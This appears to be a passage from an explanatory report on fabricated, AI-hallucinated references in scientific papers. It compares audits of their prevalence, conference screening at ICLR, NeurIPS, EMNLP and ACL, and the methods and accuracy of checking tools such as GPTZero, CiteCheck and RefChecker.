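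Other publishers' flag rates are hard to compare with Shockman's. Frontiers, a Swiss publisher with its own checking tool, flags possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts. But the tool also flags irrelevant and retracted works, and Elena Vicario, Frontiers' head of research integrity, told *Nature* that some flagged references turn out to be fine.

### Other counts of false references

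Several research groups have counted false references in other collections. The largest biomedical study is the *Lancet* audit by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026). *Fabricated citations* examined 2.47 million papers that appeared between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, only one paper in 2,828 contained any. The figure for 2025 was one paper in 458, and for the few weeks of 2026 that the audit covered it was one in 277.

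Zhao's group covered more fields, searching arXiv, bioRxiv, a 10% sample of PubMed Central, and SSRN, a server for papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. It estimated that these four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The researchers had data only up to August and assumed the trend continued to the end of the year.

Conference papers in computing have some of the highest rates of false references. Sakai and colleagues examined every paper from three computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and found false references in 0.28% of papers in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025. The share was 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of the 2025 meetings. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) found no such references in the 2021 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings.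 The company GPTZero found hallucinated references in at least 53 of more than 4,000 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (Fortune, 2026).

| Study | Where it looked | Result for 2025 | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, all subjects | 65 of more than 4,000 publications | 1.6% of publications |
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers | One paper in 458 | 0.22% of papers |
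| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | Three preprint servers and PubMed Central | 146,932 references | 0.21% to 1.91% of references |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics conferences | 275 of 10,606 papers | 2.6% of papers |
| Bienz and colleagues | High-performance computing conferences | 13 of 353 papers | 3.7% of papers |
| Fortune, on GPTZero's count | NeurIPS | At least 53 of more than 4,000 papers | 1.3% of papers |

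The estimates of 110,000 and 146,932 measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. *Nature*'s counts publications in the whole literature, while Zhao's counts references in four collections. The percentages aren't directly comparable either. A typical biomedical paper has about 50 references, so even a very small share of false references can affect a much larger share of papers.

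The *Lancet* audit's figures are also easy to confuse. The widely quoted twelvefold rise is in fabricated references, which went from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The share of papers containing any fabricated references rose about sixfold between 2023 and 2025.

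### Why two audits of the same archive disagree

The *Lancet* audit by Topaz's group and the audit by Zhao's group both examined PubMed Central, but Zhao's group reported far more hallucinated references. It estimated that the archive gained 8,140 in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz's group found in more than three years. In the second half of 2025, the rates per 10,000 papers were about 1,400 for Zhao's group and 51 for Topaz's. Most of this gap probably comes from how the two groups matched references to records.

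Topaz's group started from identifiers. Its software kept only references that carried a PubMed ID, which were 97.1 million of 125.6 million, and then did the following:

1. It fetched the record that belonged to the ID and compared it with the details in the reference.
2. If they didn't match, it used automatic rules to remove errors that came from splitting up the reference.
3. An LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then set aside references whose details only looked wrong because of formatting, such as a shortened title.
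4. It searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of them had the title, the reference counted as fabricated.

This procedure misses many invented articles, because they have no PubMed IDs of their own. The audit could find one only if the reference carried another paper's ID. It would have skipped Morley's example of the invented physics article by Holder, which has no DOI, unless somebody had attached a PubMed ID to it. Topaz and colleagues describe the 28.5 million references they left out as mostly websites, books and reports. But if only one in 1,000 of them was an invented article, that would add 28,500 cases, seven times the number in the audit.

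Zhao's group started from titles, so it could include references without any identifier. Its software searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of references. After the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove references to non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched. They then searched for those in Google Scholar.

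Even after these steps, many unmatched references are real works that the databases lack. The researchers therefore didn't label any single reference as false. They measured the share of unmatched references before LLMs were widely used, when it was fairly stable, and counted only the increase above that level as hallucinated.

This works well only if nothing else made references harder to match after 2022. Newly published works may take time to reach the databases, which could make recent reference lists look worse than old ones. But that effect would probably be gradual, and the increase was steepest from mid-2024. The software could also miss non-existent works, because it accepted a title if several papers cited it, even without a record of the work itself. It could therefore have passed the non-existent paper that Tay found with 43 citations.

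*Nature*'s result fits better with Zhao's estimate than with the *Lancet* audit. At the audit's rate of one paper in 458, a sample of 4,000 should contain about nine affected publications, but the reporters confirmed 65. *Nature*'s sample also included books and subjects outside medicine, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. Zhao's estimate is the better guide to the size of the problem, while the *Lancet* audit is more useful as a list of papers that publishers should investigate.

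### What counts as false

The studies also differ in which faults they count. Topaz and colleagues cite a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", a shortened and altered form of a real title about people with intellectual disabilities. They treat this as an error, not a fabrication. Bienz and colleagues include rephrased titles in their 38 "mysterious" references if the change goes beyond a typing error or a few missing words.

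Studies also differ in how they treat references to real works with wrong details. Sakai and colleagues count a reference as hallucinated if they find a similar paper but at least two main details, such as the authors and the venue, match no reliable source. *Nature*'s reporters would have passed many of these references because the cited works exist, and so would Zhao's software, which checked only titles. Bienz and colleagues treat wrong authors separately, and found 46 references, in 15 papers from 2025, that had more than half of the listed authors wrong.

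Each team also had to decide how closely two titles must match. Sakai and colleagues scored each pair of titles by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer title, and subtracting the result from 1. They checked by hand any reference that scored below 0.9 against every title in their databases, so a 60-character title could contain up to six wrong characters and still pass. Bienz and colleagues accepted only perfect matches, which left them with five to ten references to check by hand in a typical paper. That much manual checking is practical for 353 papers but not for 2.5 million.

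Sakai's definition of a false reference is broader than *Nature*'s, which tends to raise the rate, but the narrower search lowers it. The search covered only references that mentioned arXiv or a venue linked to the ACL, so it would usually have missed an invented journal article. The researchers therefore present 2.59% as a minimum, and it isn't possible to say how much of the difference from *Nature*'s 1.6% comes from the field and how much from the method.

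### Criticisms of the *Lancet* audit

Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods. She thinks confidence in the results depends less on the headline number than on how the researchers designed and tested the AI system and whether others can reproduce the work.

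This criticism is fair, particularly for the step in which an LLM decided which mismatches were harmless. Three reviewers tested the whole system on 500 references without knowing how it had classified them, and put its precision at 91%. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.71, which is reasonably good, but their disagreements show that some cases are hard even for people. The test also couldn't measure recall, so the LLM could have wrongly dismissed many fabricated references without lowering the 91% figure.

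At a precision of 91%, about 360 of the 4,046 references are probably not fabricated. If these false alarms are spread evenly over the three years, they would account for about 1.5 of the four cases per 10,000 papers in 2023 but make little difference to the 51 in late 2025. The true rise would then be about twentyfold, so the false alarms may make the increase look smaller than it was.

Mohammad Hosseini raised a different objection. He called the analysis "simplistic" because it treats all fabricated references alike, whether or not they serve as data. He also considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete references a bigger problem than invented ones. Both points concern how much harm the 4,046 references do, not whether the count is right.

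Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabricated references were concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers. A reader replied in the comments that the audit had looked only at open-access articles. The data therefore can't show that such journals have a higher rate of fabricated references than subscription journals, though they can show differences among open-access publishers. One open-access publisher's rate was more than 14 times that of the most selective journals in the dataset. Topaz declined to name it because a raw comparison would ignore differences in the number and type of papers.

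Another commenter searched Crossref for reference lists that name "Doe J" and "Smith J" as co-authors, since LLMs often use these placeholder names, and found more than 300 suspicious articles. One was a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine references that appeared to be invented. The audit could not have found this paper, which was behind a paywall and outside PubMed. Nobody seems to have verified the full list, but an editor could easily repeat the search.

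According to Practical Neurology, the researchers acknowledge that the audit leaves out references without PubMed IDs, covers only open-access papers and gives no figure for recall. They also state that it can't determine what caused the fabrications.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

*Nature*'s analysis can't show an increase in hallucinated references, because its sample came from a single year. The evidence that AI is responsible comes mainly from the other studies. Bienz found no hallucinated references in the 2021 proceedings, although the sample was small. In Zhao's data, the rate was stable until late 2022 and then climbed. Fields on arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the pattern held for individual papers.

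Both large audits found the steepest rise in fake references from mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). This accounts for only part of the gap, since a paper submitted at the end of 2022 would have come out by about July 2023. Zhao's group suggests that the rise followed the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants that add references automatically, which seems more convincing.

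Paper mills, which produce fraudulent papers for sale, may also have contributed. The *Lancet* audit found two authors who shared 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects ranging from gene editing to gut bacteria. This doesn't rule out AI, since paper mills can also use LLMs.

Zhao's group found that authors of affected papers had typically published less than others in their field. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers, and 32% had published none. Small teams also had higher rates than large ones. Inexperienced authors know the literature less well and are less likely to notice that a cited work doesn't exist, and small teams have fewer people who might notice.

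Bienz and colleagues expect fully invented references to disappear as models improve, because they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce one, but the evidence so far doesn't support this. In tests by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, models released in 2026 still often invented references, at least when they couldn't search the web. Published papers show the effect of better models only after a delay, but they still had the problem in 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the organisers of that year's ACL meeting checked the final versions of accepted papers and found more than 100 that cited works that do not exist.

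## Other checkers used by publishers and conferences

Computing conferences have published more about their reference checks than journal publishers have. Several of these conferences use GPTZero, a rival of Grounded AI. Some publishers have built their own tools, and one journal editor checks references with software designed to detect plagiarism.

### How GPTZero searches

GPTZero, a start-up that dates from January 2023, is best known for software that tries to detect AI-written text. Its reference checker, Hallucination Check, is a separate tool, though the company encourages editors to use the two together. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of false references that GPTZero found, the tool searches the open web, Google Scholar, PubMed, arXiv and Crossref. It also tests DOIs and web links.

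In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026), Alex Cui, GPTZero's chief technology officer, said that the tool looks up each reference's authors, title, venue and link, and flags the reference if it finds nothing or only a partial match. Veracity works in a similar way. One difference is that GPTZero has disclosed that an AI agent it trained in-house decides what to flag, while Grounded AI has not said which steps use AI.

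GPTZero claims to catch 99 of every 100 flawed references. It concedes that its rate of false alarms is higher, because the tool flags anything it can't find online, including archival documents and unpublished works. Goldman instead reports the claim as an accuracy of more than 99%, which is much less useful because a tool that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate if one reference in 100 were false.

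### 700,000 references at ICLR

The first public results came from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences. In late 2025 GPTZero scanned 300 papers under review for the 2026 meeting. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that the tool flagged 90 of them, and that people then confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 50. The other 40, or 44% of the flagged papers, were false alarms by the company's own standard.

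Three to five reviewers had already read each of the 50 papers, and most had missed the false references. Esau and colleagues warn that ICLR might have accepted some of the papers, since a few had average ratings as high as 8 out of 10. Only two papers in their list scored that well, and 40 averaged 4 or less, so the conference would probably have rejected most of them anyway.

GPTZero then worked with the conference's programme chairs. Cui told BetaKit (*Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*) that the company was checking all 20,000 or so submissions and had about a month before ICLR announced its decisions. Cui later told Naddaf and Quill that GPTZero had screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The faults included titles that matched no known publication, broken DOIs and authors with no connection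 to the cited work. The chairs said that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references.

In a retrospective on the review process, ICLR (2026) describes the same kind of check without naming GPTZero. The chairs write that the system had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it would flag a real cited paper if the authors had translated its title into English. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of submissions, therefore reviewed the flags, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people examined each flagged submission before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal.

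The chairs wouldn't tell *Nature* how many manuscripts they had rejected for fabricated references, but the conference lists its rejected submissions online. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) counts 647 such rejections, which is 3.3% of the 19,525 valid submissions and roughly 65% of the flagged manuscripts.

The 65% is a useful estimate of precision per manuscript, because the people who confirmed the faults didn't work for GPTZero. It isn't comparable with the 65% that *Nature*'s reporters confirmed for Veracity, because *Nature* checked only the 100 publications with the highest risk scores, whereas ICLR checked every flagged manuscript. ICLR also counted real works with "egregiously incorrect" details as faults, many of which *Nature* would have passed.

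The share of flagged references that were fabricated is unknown. Li and colleagues collected 807 fabricated references from the 647 rejected papers, or 9% of the 9,000 flags, but the chairs had little reason to list every one because a single confirmed case was enough to reject a paper.

The final count is also much lower than the first sample suggested. If one in six submissions had contained a hallucinated reference, as in GPTZero's sample of 300, ICLR would have rejected more than 3,000. Esau and colleagues don't describe their sample as random, and GPTZero may have chosen papers that looked suspicious. Authors also withdrew 5,042 submissions during review, some perhaps after seeing GPTZero's list.

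Other organisers can use ICLR's experience to estimate the work involved. If each flag takes two minutes, one person would need 300 hours to check 9,000 flags, and 900 hours for three rounds. The true figure was probably lower, since a checker could stop after confirming one false reference in a paper. At the same rate, checking all 700,000 references by hand would have taken more than 23,000 hours for a single round.

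In a test by Li and colleagues, who promote a rival tool called CiteTracer, GPTZero wrongly flagged 372 of 1,001 sound references (37%). Its false alarm rate at ICLR could not have been much above 1.3%, because the company passed on only that share of all references for checking. GPTZero may have filtered the ICLR flags before handing them over, or the public version of the tool may be more sensitive.

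### One hundred references at NeurIPS

In January 2026 GPTZero published a second list, this time from papers that NeurIPS had already accepted and presented. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* that the list contains 100 false references and that a staff member checked each one. They give the number of affected papers as 53 in one place and 51 in another.

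Some of the references are obviously false. One names "Firstname Lastname and Others" as the authors, and another credits a real paper about a web-browsing agent to John Doe and Jane Smith. Others would fool most readers. One, for an article on the gender wage gap, names Claudia Goldin, a famous economist who has studied the subject, but the title matches none of her works, and the journal details belong to an unrelated article.

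The company calls these "vibe citations", which it defines as references that probably came from generative AI because they contain errors that are common in AI output and rare in human writing. It lists three kinds:

- The reference combines or paraphrases the titles, authors or other details of real works.
- It contains an invented author, title, link, DOI, journal or conference.
- It alters a real work's title or authors, for example by guessing a first name from an initial or by adding and dropping co-authors.

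Spelling mistakes, dead links and missing page numbers don't count, because people often make those errors too.

This definition is broader than *Nature*'s idea of an invalid reference. The web-browsing paper credited to John Doe is real, so that reference is corrupted, not invalid. The definition is also broader than the one GPTZero had used for ICLR a month earlier, which excluded any reference whose title and authors clearly matched a real source, however wrong the rest was.

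A more serious weakness is that the definition depends on how the error arose, which nobody can tell from the reference alone. One listed entry cites a 2023 work by "Nanda, N." on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Shmatko and colleagues note that the author may be Neel Nanda, who wrote several similar articles that year. A careless person could easily have written that reference from memory.

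Another entry lists the same four authors as a real paper, but its title matches nothing and it gives only "preprint, 2024" in place of a journal. It may be false, but a tool that searches online could not distinguish it from a genuine preprint that its authors had not yet posted. An editor would have to ask the authors for a copy.

At least one group of authors responded to the list. GPTZero had reported that a reference in their paper matched no title or author and had an arXiv number that led to an unrelated article. The authors replied that a mistake had occurred when they generated the reference, and that they had meant to cite a real 2021 paper with the same first author but a different title and arXiv number. GPTZero added this to its report and kept the entry.

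The NeurIPS board offered a similar explanation for the findings as a whole, telling Goldman that authors may have given an LLM a partial description of a work and asked for a formatted reference. It also said the affected papers were "not necessarily invalidated". A sarcastic blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), took this as an admission that the field doesn't take its own references seriously. The post also asks what readers can conclude about the rest of a paper after finding one hallucinated reference.

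The board's explanation is plausible when a real paper is recognisable behind the false details. It is less plausible for one paper that accounts for 13 of the 100 references, because GPTZero reported no similar paper for 11 of them. Others readily accepted the findings. In a post that GPTZero quotes, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho thanked the company and wrote that "we have already notified" the conference's programme chairs.

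The list almost certainly understates the problem. GPTZero writes that it found hundreds of such references and published 100. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked accepted papers from four conferences with their own software. In *Phantom References*, they report that about one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that were likely hallucinated. That would be around 260 papers, five times as many as GPTZero named.

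Russinovich and colleagues count only works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, so a broader definition can't explain the gap. False alarms might explain part of it, since Badalova and Mayr found in a small test that the same software flagged about half of the sound references. GPTZero's list can't show whether they do because, as *Hallucination Detector* points out, a list of confirmed false references can show how many of them another tool catches, but not how often a tool flags sound ones.

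### Conferences that screen every submission

GPTZero has since agreed to check every reference in every submission to the 2026 meeting of EMNLP, one of the largest conferences in computational linguistics. EACL, the European conference in the same field, has adopted the same arrangement for 2027. At both conferences, senior members of the programme committee verify each reference GPTZero flags before anyone rejects a paper.

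EMNLP's policy allowed it to reject a paper for any reference it couldn't verify, but it applied a more lenient rule, according to Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026) ("258 papers rejected over reference problems"). Paperpal sells a writing tool and used the news to advertise its own checker, but its post summarises an official conference statement of 28 August 2026. EMNLP rejected a paper if at least one reference had a title that didn't exist, or if at least three references had author lists in which half or more of the names didn't match. It rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors under this rule.

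The rule is a good model for other organisers because it separates invented works from real works with wrong details. It also gives authors a number to check themselves against, which GPTZero's definitions don't.

| Fault | GPTZero's ICLR definition | GPTZero's NeurIPS definition | EMNLP 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title that doesn't exist | Counts | Counts | One is enough to reject |
| Real title, all authors wrong | Counts | Counts | Three are enough to reject |
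| Real title, one of ten authors wrong | Probably doesn't count | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Right title and authors, invented journal | Doesn't count | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Typing error or dead link | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Under the EMNLP rule, Morley's example of the *Diabetes* article with the wrong authors would not have been enough on its own to reject a paper. The rule leaves a gap, since an author could submit two references with the correct first author but invented co-authors without penalty.

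ACL ran its automated check much later, and only on the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 meeting, although reviewers spotted many non-existent references in submissions. ACL explains that the final versions no longer had to be anonymous. Other organisers should also consider anonymity before they send confidential manuscripts to an outside company.

Because ACL waited, it had to reject more than 100 papers that had already passed peer review, and some of their authors may have booked travel. Those papers must now go through the normal resubmission process. ACL doesn't name the software it used. One of the programme chairs, David Jurgens, has published a free checker designed for papers in ACL's format, so the organisers may have used that.

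GPTZero, which some conferences rely on, has announced that it plans to join Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly. GPTZero is much better funded than Grounded AI, having raised $10 million in 2024, but a sale raises the same questions about who will hold uploaded manuscripts and on what terms. Superhuman also sells AI writing tools, so it would serve both the authors writing papers and the conferences deciding whether to reject them.

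### Publishers' own tools

Journal publishers are less open about their methods. Spokespeople for Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley told *Nature* that they check references during screening and editing, but the *Nature* analysis found suspect references in publications from all five.

Frontiers is the only publisher to have given *Nature* a flag rate for its own software. Its AI tool, which runs when a manuscript arrives, flags around 5% of manuscripts. This is close to ICLR's rate, but Frontiers also flags references to irrelevant and retracted works, which ICLR didn't look for. Its share of manuscripts with suspected invented references must therefore be lower than its overall flag rate. Frontiers could estimate how common each problem is by recording what its staff conclude about a few hundred flagged manuscripts.

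In April 2025, Springer Nature launched an in-house AI tool that checks submissions for irrelevant references. A relevance check is poorly suited to finding invented works, because an LLM usually invents a title that fits the subject. The false reference to a paper on "single-session interventions for mental health", for example, would look relevant in a psychology manuscript.

Retraction Watch asked about a *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist. Chris Graf replied that the publisher was "actively exploring" hallucinated references. Graf said the problem was more complex than it looks, because authors format references in many different ways and often leave out DOIs, and simple tools produce false alarms.

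That article was an easy case, though Graf is right that finding every false reference is difficult. Even a crude tool that searched for each title and counted the failures would have put it near the top of any list for manual checking. A publisher can start with a simple rule, such as sending an editor any manuscript for which more than half of the title searches find nothing, and accept that the rule will miss papers with only one or two false references.

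### Plagiarism software in reverse

Alison Johnston of the *Review of International Political Economy* found a method that needs no new software. She uses iThenticate, Turnitin's plagiarism detector, which compares a manuscript with a large collection of published documents and highlights matching passages. Normally, a match is a warning that the author may have copied something.

In a reference list, a match suggests that the reference is real. A well-known article should already appear in many earlier papers' reference lists, with much the same authors, title and journal, so the software highlights most of the entry. An invented reference lacks these earlier citations. The software may still highlight the journal's name and a pair of authors who often publish together, each from a different source, but leave the title unhighlighted. Johnston looks for these unusual or partial matches and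 then checks the suspicious references by hand.

The method can also reveal some corrupted references. In Morley's *Diabetes* example, the title should match earlier reference lists, while the authors' names do not. For this to work, the software must check the reference list, which many journals exclude so that ordinary references don't inflate the similarity score.

Some sound references will also look suspicious. A paper from last month, an obscure report or a chapter in a regional language may not have appeared in another reference list yet. The method also fails when a false reference has spread. The non-existent paper that Tay found with 43 citations would probably match other reference lists very well, because the software looks for text that has appeared before and doesn't check whether the work exists.

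Johnston rejected a quarter of submissions after these checks, a far higher share than the 3.3% that Li and colleagues counted at ICLR. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the journal's comes from one month and a different field. Johnston also didn't report how many odd-looking references turned out to be real, so other editors can't tell how much time the method would take them. The method's main advantage is cost, because many journals already pay for iThenticate.

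### Tools for authors and readers

Guillaume Cabanac found a false reference to his own work, which gave him reason to want authors to check their references before submission. He has worked with the French national research agency, CNRS, on bibCheck, a tool that CNRS scientists can use for free. According to Naddaf and Quill, it checks whether a cited work exists and whether it has been retracted.

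These are the two most useful tests for an author, and both give fairly clear results. Naddaf and Quill don't mention any test of whether a reference is relevant or supports the claim. As with SciFlow's version of Veracity, a publisher can't count on authors to run this checker.

Michał Wójcik, who recently completed a doctorate in neuroscience at the Free University of Berlin, looks for false references in published papers. He samples references from Crossref and uses Python programs to find details that don't match. So far he has identified more than 500 papers with dead or mismatched DOIs, checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer. This approach would miss references without a DOI, but it shows that one person with free data can find hundreds of cases that publishers have missed.

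Several companies sell checks to authors. Paperpal advertises one of the longest lists of tests, and many of them resemble those that Hum documents for Alchemist Review:

- retracted works, and DOIs or web links that don't work
- journals that scholarly databases don't cover
- excessive self-citation, or a bias towards particular authors
- citations in the text with no entry in the reference list, and the reverse
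- whether the cited work supports the statement in the text

The vendor makes these claims in a post that gives no error rates to support them. As with Veracity, authors should treat a pass on the last test as only a hint.

Citely, SwanRef and CiteCheck offer much less detail. Li and colleagues report that each labels a reference as real or fake without identifying the part that is wrong, which makes them much less useful to editors. The dental trial that Morley describes is real but has a dead DOI, so "fake" would be unfair, and an editor who saw only "real" would miss the error. If a checker identified the faulty detail, the author could fix it quickly.

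## Open-source checkers and how all the tools compare

Some free checkers identify which detail in a reference is wrong, and their developers have published enough to show how the checks work and where they fail. Researchers have also tested several of these tools on references whose status they already knew. None of these tests included Veracity.

### CheckIfExist

CheckIfExist is a free web application that looks references up in three databases. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes the process, which has five main steps:

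1. The software removes formatting commands that authors often copy along with a reference from LaTeX, a typesetting system.
2. It asks Crossref for the three closest records, and tries Semantic Scholar if Crossref returns none.
3. It scores the best match on details such as the title and authors.
4. If the score is below 70 out of 100, or if any detail differs, it also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists from all three databases.
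5. It reports whether the work exists, how confident the match is and which details differ, and supplies a corrected reference.

The software compares titles by counting single-character changes, as Sakai's group did in its conference study. Author similarity is the share of the real authors' family names that appear in the reference. When the titles match well but the authors don't, the formula is:

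confidence = title similarity − 0.5 × (100 − author similarity)

In Morley's example of the *Diabetes* article, the title is right, so title similarity is 100. None of the real authors appear in the reference, so author similarity is 0 and the confidence is 50. CheckIfExist treats a work as real only if the confidence is above 50, so this real article would narrowly fail.

However, the software adds 10 points if at least two authors appear in the records of all three databases, which would raise the score to 60. It then lowers the confidence by 20 for the author mismatch and by 10 to 20 for each name that matches nothing. With three false names, the final confidence would be 10 or less. An editor would correctly learn that the article exists and that the author list is wrong. But if one database lacked the article, the software would not add the 10 points, and under the published rules the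 article would appear not to exist.

The rules could also cause false alarms. The software treats authors as potentially fabricated if they appear in some of the databases but not in all three. Taken literally, this rule would flag all of a paper's authors if OpenAlex had no record of the paper. The software also looks for capitalised words that match no known part of the reference, so it might mistake a publisher's city for an invented author.

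Abbonato chose the thresholds by comparing valid references with known hallucinations, but gives no error rates.

### CiteCheck

CiteCheck, from the company FirstPrinciples, has an LLM compare the reference with the record. It seems unrelated to the commercial CiteCheck that Li and colleagues describe. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) separated the search from the comparison in *CITECHECK* so that the LLM doesn't have to rely on its memory of the literature.

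The software first splits the reference into its parts, using an LLM only if simple rules fail. If the reference has an arXiv number, the software tries arXiv directly. It then searches for the title in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. If none of these returns a similar enough title, an LLM searches the web.

Next, an LLM receives the reference and the closest record and scores the match from 0 to 10. Its instructions tell it to ignore harmless differences, such as "et al." or punctuation. Fixed thresholds turn the score into a label:

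| Score | Label | Meaning | Probable example from Morley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.25 or more | Exact | The reference describes a real work correctly | None |
| 1.25 to just under 7.25 | Minor | The work exists but some details are wrong | The dental trial with a dead DOI |
| Below 1.25 | Major | No similar work exists | The physics article by Holder |

A second LLM reviews references whose web address or arXiv number leads to a real paper with a very different title. Khajavi and colleagues added this step because the first LLM sometimes accepted a matching link and overlooked a false title.

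"Minor" is a misleading label. Under the instructions, a reference with several wrong authors scores 4 or 5, and one that describes a different paper scores 2 or 3. These scores are all above 1.25, so they count as Minor. An editor who ignored Minor results would miss the fault in the *Diabetes* reference, and possibly some invented works that resemble real ones.

To test the tool, the researchers collected 982 real physics references. They left 356 unchanged and had GPT-4o-mini add small errors to 300 and turn the other 326 into invented works. They used 190 of the references to set the thresholds and the other 792 for the test. For comparison, they asked three general-purpose models to label the references directly, after showing each model 27 labelled examples.

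| System | Correct labels without web search | Correct labels with web search |
|---|---|---|
| CiteCheck | 82.9% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 78.0% |

CiteCheck did best on invented works. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.3 out of 100 for Major faults but 81.7 for Minor ones, probably because an abbreviated journal name and a wrong one can be hard for software to distinguish.

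The result for invented works is probably too favourable. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to blend two subfields and include a made-up name in each title, producing works such as one on quantum gravitational waves "Using the HelioTrace Method". False references in real manuscripts are often closer to real titles. The one that Naddaf and Quill examined, on single-session interventions for mental health, contains no unusual words. Physics is also an easy field to search, since 85% of the references led to arXiv.

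CiteCheck's lead over general models that search the web also depends on its own web search. When the researchers turned it off and left only the database searches, accuracy fell 6 points, to slightly below Claude's result with web search. They acknowledge that they can't tell from this experiment how much the database searches contribute.

The searches took 8.7 seconds per reference on average. Invented works took 13 seconds because the software tries every source before stopping. A list of 60 references would therefore take almost nine minutes if the software checked them one at a time, plus the time for the LLM comparisons. That is fast enough for a journal, but an author might find it slow.

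### RefChecker, HalluCiteChecker and CiteAudit

**RefChecker.** Russinovich and colleagues built this tool for their study of accepted conference papers. It works in two stages, according to the project's page, Russinovich's *RefChecker*. Ordinary code first compares each reference with Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Crossref. It passes a reference to the second stage if it finds no record, if a link or identifier fails or leads to another paper, or if the reference lists at least three authors and fewer than 60% of them match. An LLM then searches the web for each of these references and rates it as a likely, uncertain or unlikely hallucination.

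The 60% rule works well for the pattern Topaz and colleagues found, in which invented authors follow a correct first author. If only the first of four authors is correct, the match is 25% and the reference goes to the second stage. If two of three are correct, the match is 67%, so the invented third author alone doesn't send the reference there.

Users have to distinguish the ordinary errors RefChecker reports from its hallucination ratings. The page shows sample results for "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's LLMs. RefChecker reports 55 errors in the paper's references, though the paper came out five years before ChatGPT. One error is that the paper names "Minh-Thang Luong" where the database has "Thang Luong".

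The page also warns that GPT-4o may invent DOIs when it extracts references from a manuscript. The checker would then report an error that it had introduced itself.

**HalluCiteChecker** (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) takes a much simpler approach. It extracts the references from a PDF, finds the title in each one and searches stored copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP for a title that is at least 90% similar. It works without an internet connection, so a reviewer can check a confidential manuscript without sending it to anyone. It also uses no generative AI, which some conferences restrict in peer review.

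It took about 7 seconds per paper on a recent laptop and up to 35 seconds on the slowest of three machines. It spent most of that time reading the PDF. Organisers can give authors and reviewers the same fixed copy of the database, so they all get the same result.

The three databases hold mostly computing research and preprints, so the program would flag most of the references in a medical manuscript unless the user added another database. It also compares only titles, so it would pass a reference that gives a real paper's title with invented authors.

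Sakai and colleagues report that the program found the hallucinated references they had already identified at a 2025 conference. This is weak evidence of recall, because they had found those references with much the same method, and the test would leave out any that the method had missed.

*CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker and a large set of test references. The checker first compares a reference with those it has already verified. If it finds no close match, it searches Google, reads the top results and has an LLM compare the details. It searches Google Scholar and other scholarly sources only if that fails.

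The first step passes a reference immediately if its similarity score against a verified one is above 0.92. This saves time, but a false version of a popular reference, with one author changed, might be similar enough to pass without any search.

### An independent test of five tools

Developers wrote most of the accounts above and have an interest in good results. Badalova and Mayr, who work at a German social science institute, tested five open tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had faults, including wrong titles, authors, journals and DOIs.

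| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

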